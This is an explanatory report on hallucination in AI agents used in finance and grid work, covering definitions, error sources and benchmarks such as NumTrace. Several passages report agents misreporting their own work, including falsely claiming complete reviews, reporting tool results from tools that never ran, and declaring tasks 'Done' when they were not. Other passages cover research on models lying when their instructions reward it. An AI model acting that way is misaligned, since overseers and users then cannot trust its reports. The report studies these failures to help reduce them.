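# Reducing Hallucinations in AI Agents Used in Finance, Energy and Other High-Risk Work

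## What a hallucination is when an AI agent does the work

AI agents are computer programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step work, such as looking up records, running calculations, and then reporting a result or acting on it. Brokerage firms are trying them on document review and trade surveillance, and grid operators on maintenance requests and network studies. Sometimes an agent states something false in the same tone as everything else it writes, or acts on it, and engineers call that error a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. The word now covers so many kinds of error that two people comparing hallucination rates may be counting different things.

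### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model is trained to produce text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁), and training adjusts the model to give high probability to real passages from a huge body of text. This favors true statements only indirectly, to the extent that the training text is accurate.

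Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) give a small example from a textbook in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*. They asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, for the combined power of three electrical loads. It returned the correct active power (900 W) and apparent power (913.2 VA), but gave the reactive power as 100 var. The first two numbers determine the third, which should be √(913.2² − 900²) ≈ 154.7 var. Nothing in the answer's layout marks the error, so a reader would have to redo the calculation to find it. A 2026 frontier model would be very unlikely to make this mistake, but it produces its numbers by the same mechanism.

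An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and using their results to choose its next step. A tool call is a structured request from the model to a program such as a database, calculator or simulator. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the output to the text the model continues from.

Suppose an engineer asks whether the grid would stay within its limits if a certain transmission line failed. The agent writes a plan to fetch the network's present layout and loading, take the line out and recompute. It then writes a tool call to a power-flow solver, a program that computes voltages and line loadings from physical equations. The agent compares the solver's results with the limits and either answers or takes another step, such as calling an optimiser to look for a corrective measure. Rojas and colleagues, who give this example,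 note that the number of steps isn't known in advance. They also separate read tools, which fetch or compute, from write tools, which change something outside the agent by, for example, sending a control command, altering a schedule or submitting a market bid.

Errors can enter at each of these steps, partly because the agent has access only to what its tools returned, not to the grid itself. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a "belief state", the agent's running picture of the environment. Each result updates this picture, and each new plan starts from it. When the model writes its answer, the solver's numbers and the model's own words are in the same text, and according to Rojas and colleagues, the model has no built-in way to tell a number the solver computed from one the model wrote.

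### The definition and the choice inside it

A hallucination is a claim that an AI system presents as fact, or acts on, without support in its sources or in the world. An agent's sources include documents, tool results and the log of what it has done so far.

The words "in its sources or in the world" cover two different standards, and many disputes about hallucination are about which one to apply. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and answers that he is a fictional character with no address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering would not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state which reference settles what is true,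 how much of that reference the model could see, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

The proposal applies easily to finance and energy. When an agent summarizes a company's filing, the authority is the filing, and when it reports the present load on a power line, the authority is the latest measurement. If a task supplies no source, the agent's claims have to be judged against the facts of the real world.

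Once the authority is fixed, a claim can either contradict it or add something it doesn't support. Liu and colleagues invent a news item in which TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A summary that says TechCorp beat expectations contradicts its source, which is called an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that TechCorp will close a plant, the addition is extrinsic, because nothing in the article supports it or rules it out, and it may even be true. Liu and colleagues would label such a claim "unknown" and would not automatically count it as a hallucination. That is too lenient for high-risk work, because an auditor can't rely on a sentence that can't be traced to a record, even if it might be true. An unsupported addition therefore counts as a hallucination whenever the task ties the agent to its sources. Some newer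 work, including *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data instead of the supplied source, so its figures are not directly comparable with source-based ones.

A second common distinction, independent of the first, is between unfaithful answers, which depart from the source, and unfactual answers, which are false. An answer can be one without being the other, as *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) notes. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief*, the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. That answer is correct but unfaithful to the text, whereas 2001 would have been faithful but wrong.

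Faithfulness is easier to check than truth because the checker needs only the answer and the evidence. Checking truth requires someone or something that already has the right answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports an argument, based on roughly this difference, for treating factuality and hallucination as separate concepts.

### Errors that only resemble hallucination

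Suppose an agent reports a credit rating from a database that missed last night's downgrade. The database supports the claim but is out of date, so fixing the error takes better data, not a better model. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account of a 2026 engineering panel, relays the warning that stale data "leads directly to hallucinations", which confuses outdated support with no support. The two faults overlap in one case. If the record carries a date, and the agent drops it and calls the rating current, the agent has added the word "current" without support.

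A tool can also return a wrong value, or a right one in misleading words. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) covers the software that turns a program's internal result into text for the model. That text may omit how much of the data the search covered, whether the list of results is complete, or whether a value is an estimate. If a search stops after the first thousand rows and the tool returns "no matches", an agent that reports no matches is repeating the tool's error. But if an agent requests the 2024 figure by mistake and presents it as the figure for 2025, the claim is a hallucination, because the tool returned what the agent requested and that result never supported the claim.

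Ambiguous questions produce a different failure, in which the agent answers a question the user didn't ask. Khuhro gives the example "Which outages impact COI?" To a grid operator in the western United States, COI is the California-Oregon Intertie. A general-purpose chatbot may take it to mean a certificate of insurance, and its answer about insurance could be entirely accurate. The remedy is for the agent to ask the user which meaning is intended. Lin and colleagues count misread goals as hallucinations, but that makes the category too broad to be of much use, since comparing the answer with its sources would reveal no error.

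Deliberate deception is the hardest of the four to separate from hallucination. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes them by incentive. A hallucinating model gets a plain question wrong, whereas a lying model can give the true answer but gives a false one because its instructions reward that, as when it plays a salesperson who must sell by any means. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to ascribe intentions to language models. It defines deception as a misrepresentation that can cause some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit.

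Checking a compliance memo against its sources can catch a false sentence whether the model lacked the information it needed or had the right answer and gave another. The cause matters for the fix, because better records help only in the first case. Liu and colleagues try to exclude cases like the second from hallucination by treating "incentive errors" separately, where training or prompting leads an uncertain model to sound sure. Under their formal test, though, any output containing a false claim is a hallucination, so incentive errors that produce false claims still count.

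### Four hard cases

Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a company's 2025 revenue. The agent searches the company's filings, finds nothing, and supplies a figure anyway, which happens to be correct. The figure is still a hallucination, because the filings are the authority for this task and they don't support it. This standard may seem harsh, but the agent will also supply a figure the next time a search finds nothing, and it won't keep guessing correctly. If the analyst had asked a chatbot with no sources attached, the answer could only have been judged against the actual revenue and would have passed, though nobody could have told from the answer alone that it was correct.

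A claim can also be false without being a hallucination, as when a filing contains a typing error and the agent copies it exactly. The claim has the support that the task requires, though it may do just as much damage as a hallucination. This judgment depends on which source ranks highest. If the firm had named the audited accounts as the authority and given the agent access to them, the same copied figure would be the agent's error. Attributing the figure to its source also helps, because "the filing gives revenue of $2.1 billion" is true even if the filing is wrong, unlike "revenue was $2.1 billion".

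Agents also make claims about their own work, and sometimes report checks they never ran. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review jobs, such as auditing a billing service's security or vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. The material was always short enough for the model to take in at once, and a file counted as seen if the agent had read even one distinctive line of it. Even so, in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent had not seen every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth it admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents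 that had seen every file.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination because the evidence against an overclaim is in the agent's own records, not in the input or in world knowledge. If the log counts as one of the agent's sources, this distinction disappears, and a false claim to have read a file is a hallucination that is unusually easy to catch. The 27.5% that leave out the gap are harder to treat as hallucinations, because such a report may contain no false claim. It still misleads the reader, and a sentence-by-sentence check will pass it.

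The surrounding software can contribute to this kind of error. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, agents reported tool results although no tool had run. The models were mostly old, and the set-up caused much of the problem. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer together, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a subtler case. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to a different place from the one the user's pending request drew on. The tests had run, but passing them did not show that the job was finished.

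An agent can take a wrong action without writing anything false. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tries to open the conversation with Mark. The click fails, the screen still shows the conversation with Mike, and the agent sends Mark's password to Mike. Its action depended on the claim that Mark's conversation was open, which the screen contradicted.

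*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) provides a usable test for such cases, which is to list the action's preconditions and check whether the agent treated any of them as true when it was false, absent or drawn only from untrusted content. If so, the agent hallucinated, because it acted on an unsupported claim. If every precondition holds and the action is still a bad one, the fault is in the planning. For example, an agent that has the correct loadings for two lines but schedules maintenance for the worse week has made a planning error. Somebody has to write the list beforehand, because the preconditions aren't evident from the action itself.

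### What makes a use high-risk

The same hallucination can be trivial in one job and disastrous in another, depending on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how fast it takes effect, and how easily somebody notices the error.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government, covers both severity and reversibility. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email to an outside party, and a contract or sale creates further obligations. IMDA also warns that agents can make decisions too fast for oversight to stop a harmful one. The framework describes a software company, Dayos, that scored every type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and other requests that made up 60% of the total scored low enough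 to be fully automated, while changes to security settings scored in the top tier.

Detecting errors gets less attention than it deserves, since even a reversible error stays in place if nobody notices it. Rojas and colleagues observe that a language model gives correct and incorrect numbers with the same confidence and in the same format, so an operator cannot tell which are correct without running the trusted tool again.

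The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokerage firms, most often sees generative AI used to summarise and extract information from large volumes of data. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA executive Ruppert, also lists agents that watch for market manipulation and money laundering, and agents that execute trades.

Typical tasks in energy include the network study described earlier and checking requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, compare the checking done at California's grid operator to airport security, because every entry needs verification and a single error can have serious consequences. Khuhro reports that by 2026 the operator's agents were going through more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, while human reviewers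 made the final decisions.

In both of these energy tasks, the agent mostly reads and computes, and a person acts on the result, so the danger depends on how severe a missed fault would be and how hard a wrong number is to spot. A trading agent places orders directly, and a mistaken order may already have gone through by the time anyone notices it.

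## How errors enter an agent's work, spread and are measured

An agent can make an error long before it writes its answer, and the answer alone rarely shows where the error occurred. Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by stage: reasoning (which includes reading the request), execution, perception, memory, and communication between agents. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop of planning, searching and summarizing, and examines the agent's writing more closely. Most agent errors in finance or grid work fit within these two schemes.

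### Where an error can enter

Errors can start with an ambiguous request. "The latest quarter", for example, means different periods depending on the day of the question. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 220 investment-research tasks, deliberately includes such ambiguities because real requests contain them. Agents seldom pursue the wrong goal altogether, but they more often miss part of the request. An agent asked for a company's debt excluding leases, for instance, may report a carefully calculated figure that includes them. Zhan and colleagues tested six deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports. In the five whose planning they could see, between 0.4% and 3.9% of planned actions departed from what the user wanted, while the share of the user's conditions that no action addressed ranged from 4% to 28%.

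A plan can leave out a necessary step, add a pointless one or put the steps in the wrong order. Lin and colleagues attribute all three faults to a poor understanding of which steps depend on which. In the line-failure study described earlier, an agent that runs the solver before removing the line gets voltages and loadings for the intact grid, and may report that the grid passes.

Retrieval can fail to give the model the record it needs to answer a question. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial agents, includes a question about the three largest positions that Jefferies Financial Group held at the end of 2025 and how much each had changed in value over the quarter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left out the largest, a $796.5 million stake in an index fund, and gave the change in an Alphabet holding instead. It had copied both Alphabet values exactly and subtracted them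 correctly. In a separate trial, searches of the kind it used retrieved all the necessary passages for only 10% of top-three questions, so the index-fund row may well have been missing from the passages it read.

The model can also fail to use a passage it receives. Zhan and colleagues found that the agents relied heavily on what they retrieved early and used much less of what they retrieved later, even when the later material was more relevant. They were also more likely to ignore evidence that appeared in only a few passages than equally relevant evidence repeated in many. This is a concern in finance, where a corrected figure may appear in one amended filing and the old one in a dozen news articles.

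An agent can choose the wrong tool, or choose the right one and fill in the request badly. Lin and colleagues attribute these errors to vague documentation, tools that have changed since the model's training, and a failure to notice that the task can't be done with the information available. For example, a planner might ask for a study of tomorrow's evening peak when no load forecast is available. If the agent makes up a plausible load because the solver requires one, the solver returns precise results for conditions nobody has forecast, with no sign that the load was invented. Other bad requests fail visibly, so the agent can try something else. In the FrontierFinance tests, 26.7% of the web pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that no search in that run had turned up, because the model had produced the addresses from memory. These addresses failed more often than those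 found by searching, either because the model had invented them or because the site blocked automated readers.

A faulty grid meter is a data problem, like the out-of-date credit rating, although Lin and colleagues count a drifting sensor as a source of perception hallucinations. The agent's own error at this stage is misreading a correct display.

On long jobs, an agent depends on its notes, which can lose details when it condenses them and can go out of date. Suppose an agent that reviews outage requests for a power grid notes on Monday that a line is out for repair. The line returns to service on Tuesday, but on Wednesday the agent relies on the old note and rejects a request for an outage elsewhere that the grid could easily have handled. If the note had wrongly listed the line as in service, the agent could have approved an outage that the grid couldn't handle.

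An agent can have the right evidence and still misreport it. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a report on the toy maker Pop Mart written by the model Kimi K3. The model had retrieved data implying that the share price had fallen about 17% since the start of the year, but it reported a change of +16.6%. When several agents share the work, each message between them can introduce the same kind of error, and the recipient may have no access to the evidence behind the message.

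### How errors add up over many steps

The usual way to estimate an agent's accuracy over many steps is to multiply the probabilities that each step is right. If each of n steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, all n are right with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 95% accurate per step completes five steps without error about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). One that is 99% accurate per step completes fifty steps without error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and it would need about 99.9% accuracy per step to raise that to 95%.

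Fifty steps is a realistic length. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 46 tool calls per question in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and in AgenticFinBench one configuration of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made a median of 75. But that configuration came second of eighteen for quality, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, whose median was three. This would be hard to explain if any failed call made the final answer wrong. Many calls are searches that find nothing useful and only take time, so a count of calls overstates the number of steps that have to be right.

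Checks and second attempts can also make an error-free run more likely. If a check catches four out of five errors and the agent gets those steps right on the second attempt, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of completing fifty steps without an error rises from 8% to 61%. Some tools have checks built in. A database will reject a malformed query, for example, but accept a well-formed one for the wrong year.

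Errors also cluster on hard tasks. If an agent gets every step right on the easy half of its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half, its average is still 95% per step. But it completes about 50% of fifty-step tasks without error, nearly all of them easy, instead of the 8% that a uniform error rate would give. Benchmark results look more like this than like a uniform error rate. The system Zhang and colleagues built at their own company, Samaya AI, met 80% of the essential criteria on the easiest third of FrontierFinance and 37% on the hardest. Multiplying the average per-step accuracy therefore underestimates how often agents succeed overall and greatly overestimates how often they succeed on hard tasks. Clustering also makes checking less effective, because a second model that reads the same misleading table may well make the same mistake.

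The formula leaves out one kind of dependence, in which an early error causes later ones. The later errors make an imperfect run worse by adding false claims, more of which are consistent with one another. They do not lower the chance of a perfect run, because the first error has already ruled that out.

The evidence on how often early errors lead to later ones is mixed. Zhan and colleagues broke each agent's work into single actions and claims, and found that only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions rested on earlier hallucinations. The spread looked more serious when they also linked false claims to later claims that followed from them. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that set off others fell in the first third of the run. Some of that skew is to be expected, because an error near the end has fewer later steps to affect. Part of the spread may also be agents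 restating early mistakes in their final reports, because a claim that repeats another can count as following from it. Still, for most of the agents, wrong final answers often came after a fabrication in an intermediate summary, which is a reason to check early findings before an agent builds on them.

These rates are not a reliable guide to ordinary work. The test had 100 questions: 75 were those on which two trial agents had hallucinated most, and the researchers altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. On these questions, 22% to 32% of claims either had no support in what the agent had retrieved or cited the wrong document.

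### Right number, wrong account

An agent can keep a number unchanged through every stage of its work and still use it in a false sentence. Zhu and colleagues built NumTrace to count such cases. Its 540 questions draw on 2,163 documents from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings. The benchmark uses a frozen copy of these documents so that later amendments can't change the answers. Of the questions, 120 cover ordinary financial statements, 200 cover tables of deferred pay owed to executives, and 220 cover Form 13F, on which investment managers list their holdings each quarter.

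In NumTrace, a number's binding is what the number refers to, and it has five parts: entity, concept, period, unit and scope. Scope distinguishes, for example, one firm's holding from that of a whole group. NumTrace gives each numerical claim three separate verdicts. The value check compares the claim's digits with those in the cited record or, for a computed figure, repeats the arithmetic. The binding check tests whether the number refers to the same thing in the agent's claim as in the record. The support check tests whether the cited source is authoritative and current, and whether it backs both the number and its meaning.

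One question was how many shares of the video-game publisher Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held on December 31, 2022, including shares reported by affiliated managers. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. This passes the value check because the agent copied the number exactly from the filings. But 256 is only one affiliated firm's holding. The group's total across three filers was 2,854,645, more than 11,000 times as many. The claim therefore fails the binding check on entity and scope, and it fails the support check because the cited row does not cover the whole group.

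A program that only searched the filing for "256" would have approved this answer. One that only compared the answer with the correct total would have rejected it without showing the cause, which matters because more careful copying would not have helped. Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". It is still a hallucination because nothing in the filings supports the claim that the group held 256 shares.

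Errors in the other parts of a binding are less dramatic. An agent asked for ExxonMobil's debt due within a year gave $4,892 million, which covers long-term debt due within a year but not bank loans. The full figure was $4,955 million. Another agent took Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt from a first-quarter report and presented it as the year-end figure. A third read a JPMorgan table in dollars as if it were in thousands, so $542 became "$0.54 million". That last claim passes the value check because the check ignores factors of a thousand, which the binding check covers. A high value score therefore shows only that the agent copied the digits well.

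For N claims, let Vᵢ be 1 if claim i passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and let Bᵢ be the same for binding. The rate of right-number, wrong-account errors is

r = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ).

Each term is 1 only when the value is right and the binding is wrong. The two pass rates alone don't determine r. If 90 of 100 claims pass each check, r is 0 when the same ten claims fail both, and 10% when ten claims fail one check and a different ten fail the other. NumTrace therefore keeps both verdicts for every claim. Earlier systems such as FinGround and VeriFin also check what a number refers to, but they combine that verdict with the verdict on the value in a single label.

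Zhu and colleagues tested three agents on the benchmark in October 2026. The percentages below are shares of the claims their program could score.

| Filing type | Agent | Value | Binding | Support | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 1.8 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 0.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.6 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 5.4 |
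| Deferred pay | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 99.1 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.4 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 6.2 |
| Form 13F | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.9 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 18.2 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 97.7 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 17.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 34.3 |

The agents rarely miscopied a number. Among claims that failed any check, the error was a correct number attached to the wrong account in 82% of cases for Claude, 77% for GPT and 68% for DeepSeek. These figures include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%.

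Questions about group holdings made up 11% of the benchmark but produced 44% of the right-number, wrong-account errors. In half of those errors, the agent gave one filer's own position as the group's. Claude, for instance, reported 23,240,649 Broadcom shares for Prudential's group, which held 28,526,203; the lower figure was the holding of its affiliate Jennison Associates. Binding was right for only 42% to 48% of claims about groups, against 88% to 100% when the question concerned one filer's position on the same form. Group holdings are harder because the agent has to work out from a column of manager names which rows count towards the total, and the rule for doing so is in the form's instructions, not beside the number.

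In a few cases the misattributed figure equaled the correct answer. One agent, asked for the limit on salary deferrals in Apple's 2022 proxy statement, took 50% from the 2024 statement. The limit had not changed, so comparing the figure with the correct answer would not have revealed the mistake. Using the wrong year's statement would produce a false figure for any company that had changed its limit.

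### How far the NumTrace figures can be trusted

The main pattern looks solid, but the exact percentages are less certain. The group questions cover only nine usable groups of managers. When Zhu and colleagues resampled whole groups to account for this, the plausible range for Claude's binding rate on these questions was 29% to 68%. Each agent also answered each question only once.

An agent could look things up only by writing up to six search queries, each of which returned five passages. In the trial mentioned earlier, six searches found everything needed for just 57% of the questions that could be tested this way. An agent free to browse would probably do better on 13F holdings, although it wouldn't learn which affiliates to count just by searching more.

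Zhu and colleagues examined 224 of Claude's apparent failures and found that 172 were mistakes by the automatic scorer, such as marking a refusal as a missing answer. Correcting these mistakes raised Claude's binding rate from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same outputs. Any hallucination rate from an automatic scorer that nobody has debugged in this way deserves suspicion. Zhu and colleagues fitted the corrections to Claude's outputs and applied them unchanged to the other two agents, which may give Claude a slight advantage.

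A financial analyst later checked 360 of the scored claims against the filings. The analyst's judgments put the share of all claims with the right binding at 88.0%, compared with 90.6% under the program's scoring. The program had passed some wrong claims and failed some right ones. It was too lenient on group holdings, where the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled claims it had passed and reinstated only one of the 59 it had failed. The correct answers depend on 216 written rules, 194 of which were the researchers' own choices, so another team could reasonably arrive at somewhat different reference figures.

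### Final scores, hallucination rates and coverage

Claude Opus 5.5 passed the binding check on 93.8% of its scored claims in NumTrace. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, which tracks how well agents do the core work of a financial analyst, the same model ranked third on November 19, 2026 with 67.85%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 (69.47%) and Gemini 4 Neon (68.56%). The two percentages come from different tasks and measure different things. NumTrace's covers only numbers that the agent stated and the program could trace. A score for the whole task also falls when the agent leaves something out, picks the wrong method or gives up.

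Such scores change considerably depending on whether incomplete answers earn partial credit. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, the leaderboard's previous version, reports that no model scored above 58% with partial credit and that all scored below 46% when everything had to be right. A firm that intends to use the answers without further work should look at the second figure.

FrontierFinance comes closer to measuring completeness. Its experts wrote 11,543 yes-or-no criteria for the 220 tasks, and a system's score is the average share of criteria its answers meet. In the August 2026 results, the Samaya system led with 56.0%, and Claude Fable 5, with freely available finance tools, was the best of the others at 49.2%. Samaya also built the benchmark, so its system's score needs some outside confirmation. An answer could also meet every criterion and still contain a false statement that no criterion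 covers, without losing points.

Zhou and colleagues tried to close that gap. They gave 230 real requests to eighteen configurations of model and software and scored each answer for quality. Then they checked each answer's individual claims, first against the agent's own record of what it had retrieved and then against outside evidence. They counted a claim as hallucinated only if the record did not support it and outside evidence contradicted it. The configuration that had ranked first on quality alone, which used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, lost 7.58 points after this check and fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol moved into first place with a score of 89.20 out of 100.

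Their hallucination rates depend heavily on whether claims or answers are counted. Between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. A report with forty claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim, so a compliance officer who signs whole reports needs the rate per report.

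The rankings depend just as much on how hallucination is defined. GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in the smallest share of answers, 0.9%, but 14.78% of its claims were true statements unsupported by anything it had retrieved. The DeepSeek configuration that fell to fourth hallucinated in 41.7% of its answers, but only 1.48% of its claims were true and unsupported. Someone who wants a quick and accurate briefing would prefer GPT-6 Astra, but each of its unsupported claims would need a source before it could go in an audit file.

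All of these numbers describe a model together with the software around it. In AgenticFinBench, differences in that software accounted for 28.6% of the variation in true-but-unsupported claims, and differences between models accounted for 8.8%. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 67 auditing cases, in which they had to verify tagged figures in company filings. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy ranged from 15.92% to 46.77% depending on the agent framework. The study also covered trading, hedging and market analysis, and a different system performed best in each of the four kinds of work. A bank therefore can't infer much about its own agent from the underlying model's leaderboard score, or about how well the agent audits from how well it trades.

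Coverage, the share of cases that an agent answers itself, can distort any of these figures. Zhan and colleagues included fifty short-answer questions, half of them unanswerable. Salesforce's agent had the best overall score, 40%, by correctly refusing twenty of the unanswerable questions while answering none of the answerable ones. An agent that refused all fifty would have scored 50%. Google's agent, which recognized none of the unanswerable questions, scored 6%.

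NumTrace has a milder form of the same problem. Claude declined to give 17.4% of the figures the questions called for, GPT 17.8% and DeepSeek only 3.3%, so some of DeepSeek's extra errors may come from attempting figures that the others declined to give. The scorer also could not assess 36.8% of the numbers Claude wrote, compared with 4.3% of GPT's and 20.8% of DeepSeek's. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues decline to rank the three agents.

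Suppose one agent answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers only 60 and gets 57 right. The first has the better final score, 80% against 57%, but it also gives users 20 wrong answers, compared with 3 from the second. Which agent is better for a firm depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether the firm has people to handle the 40 questions the second agent didn't answer.

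## Taking facts from records and calculations from tools

Many hallucinations come from relying on a language model for things that other software supplies better, such as a figure in a filing or the loading on a power line. Designers of agents for finance and energy therefore often take facts from records and calculations from programs, and use the model to interpret the request, choose what to look up or run, and explain the result. Rojas and colleagues apply this to power grids with a rule that an agent may report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. If the check fails, the agent should report the failure and give no number.

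Their tests show how badly a model can do without the tool. They randomly altered the data for standard test networks, so that memorized solutions would not help, and asked GPT-5.5 and two other models for the voltages and power flows. Without a solver, GPT-5.5's average error in the power on a line was about 3 MW in a 14-bus network (buses are the points where lines, generators and loads connect) and 99 MW in a 118-bus network. With a solver, it was 0.0025 MW in both. The researchers used the same solver for the reference answers, so a tiny error was expected, but it does show that the model reported the solver's numbers accurately.

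Records can help just as much. In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to answer 40 questions about which parts of a network connect to each other. It got 70% right unaided and 97.5% right when the prompt included verified connection data. Adding the data corrected eleven answers and didn't make any correct answer wrong.

The rule can't apply where no trusted tool exists. Rojas and colleagues also had models forecast wind power directly. Software could check only that each forecast had 288 values within the turbine's range, so a bad forecast could easily pass.

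### How retrieval works

To retrieve facts from text, software first splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and stores them with labels such as source and date. When a question arrives, the agent turns it into a search query. The search program scores passages by the words they share with the query, or by similarity of meaning, which it estimates by comparing lists of numbers computed from the two texts. It can also use the labels to exclude passages, such as rules no longer in force. A slower, more thorough program often re-ranks the best candidates. The software then adds the top few to the model's prompt, with an instruction to answer only from them or say that the evidence is insufficient.

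In an example from Rojas and colleagues, the voltage at a connection point has been 1.062 times its nominal value for 90 seconds, and an operator wants to know what the grid code requires. The search returns a clause that sets the limit at 1.05 and requires the operator to curtail local generation once the voltage has exceeded it for more than 60 seconds. The model applies the clause and cites it. If the software had split the clause just before the 60-second condition, the model might have told the operator to curtail generation even if the voltage had been over the limit for only ten seconds.

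Tables are even easier to damage, because a number's meaning depends on its column heading, on a line such as "in millions" at the top, and sometimes on a footnote. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, using 1,000 questions about company filings. The models received three whole pages per question and had to quote the text containing their answer. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line, which contains four numbers, but answered −2,874 instead of the correct figure, 3,145, which was in the next column.

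Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers came with a genuine quotation that contained the reported digits. In 57% of them the scale or unit was wrong, and another 30% took a figure from the right line but the wrong period or column. These small models were given the whole page. Frontier models read tables much better, but a passage cut from the middle of a table may have no headings for any model to read. For 30 of the 875 answerable questions, even the whole page containing the figure did not give its units. Software can reduce these problems by keeping each table in one piece, or by repeating its headings and units in every passage cut from it.

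Amended filings cause a different problem. When a company corrects an annual report, the original stays in the database, and the two versions may share nearly all their wording, so a search that ranks by similarity may return either one. Keeping only the latest filing can lose information, because an amendment may contain only the changed sections. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for financial search agents, treats search snippets only as pointers and requires agents to open the document itself to verify the entity, period, unit, definition and version of the data.

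### What structured data adds

Structured data labels each number, so an agent doesn't have to infer its meaning from the layout of a page. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced its XBRL requirement in 2009, and companies now tag the figures in their financial statements by concept, period, unit and entity. The SEC also offers the tagged values free through a programming interface, as *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) describes. An agent can request one company's revenue for one year and receive a single value with these tags attached.

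*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) measured the benefit of a structured source, a commercial database of figures that analysts had checked. It tested models on 500 questions, such as what a company's revenue was in a given quarter. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% correctly with the database and web search, but 19.8% with web search alone. Gemini 3 Pro answered 90.6% correctly with both and 69.2% with web search alone.

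Claude's 71-point gap greatly exaggerates the value of structured data. In 55% of its web-only runs, Claude found relevant information but didn't give a definite answer. Its search tool also returned only snippets, while the other companies' tools could open whole pages. Gemini's 21-point gap is a better guide, though probably still too high. Both authors work for Daloopa, the vendor whose database supplied the questions, the correct answers and the structured tools. The right figure was therefore always in the database, and a bank can't count on that with its own data.

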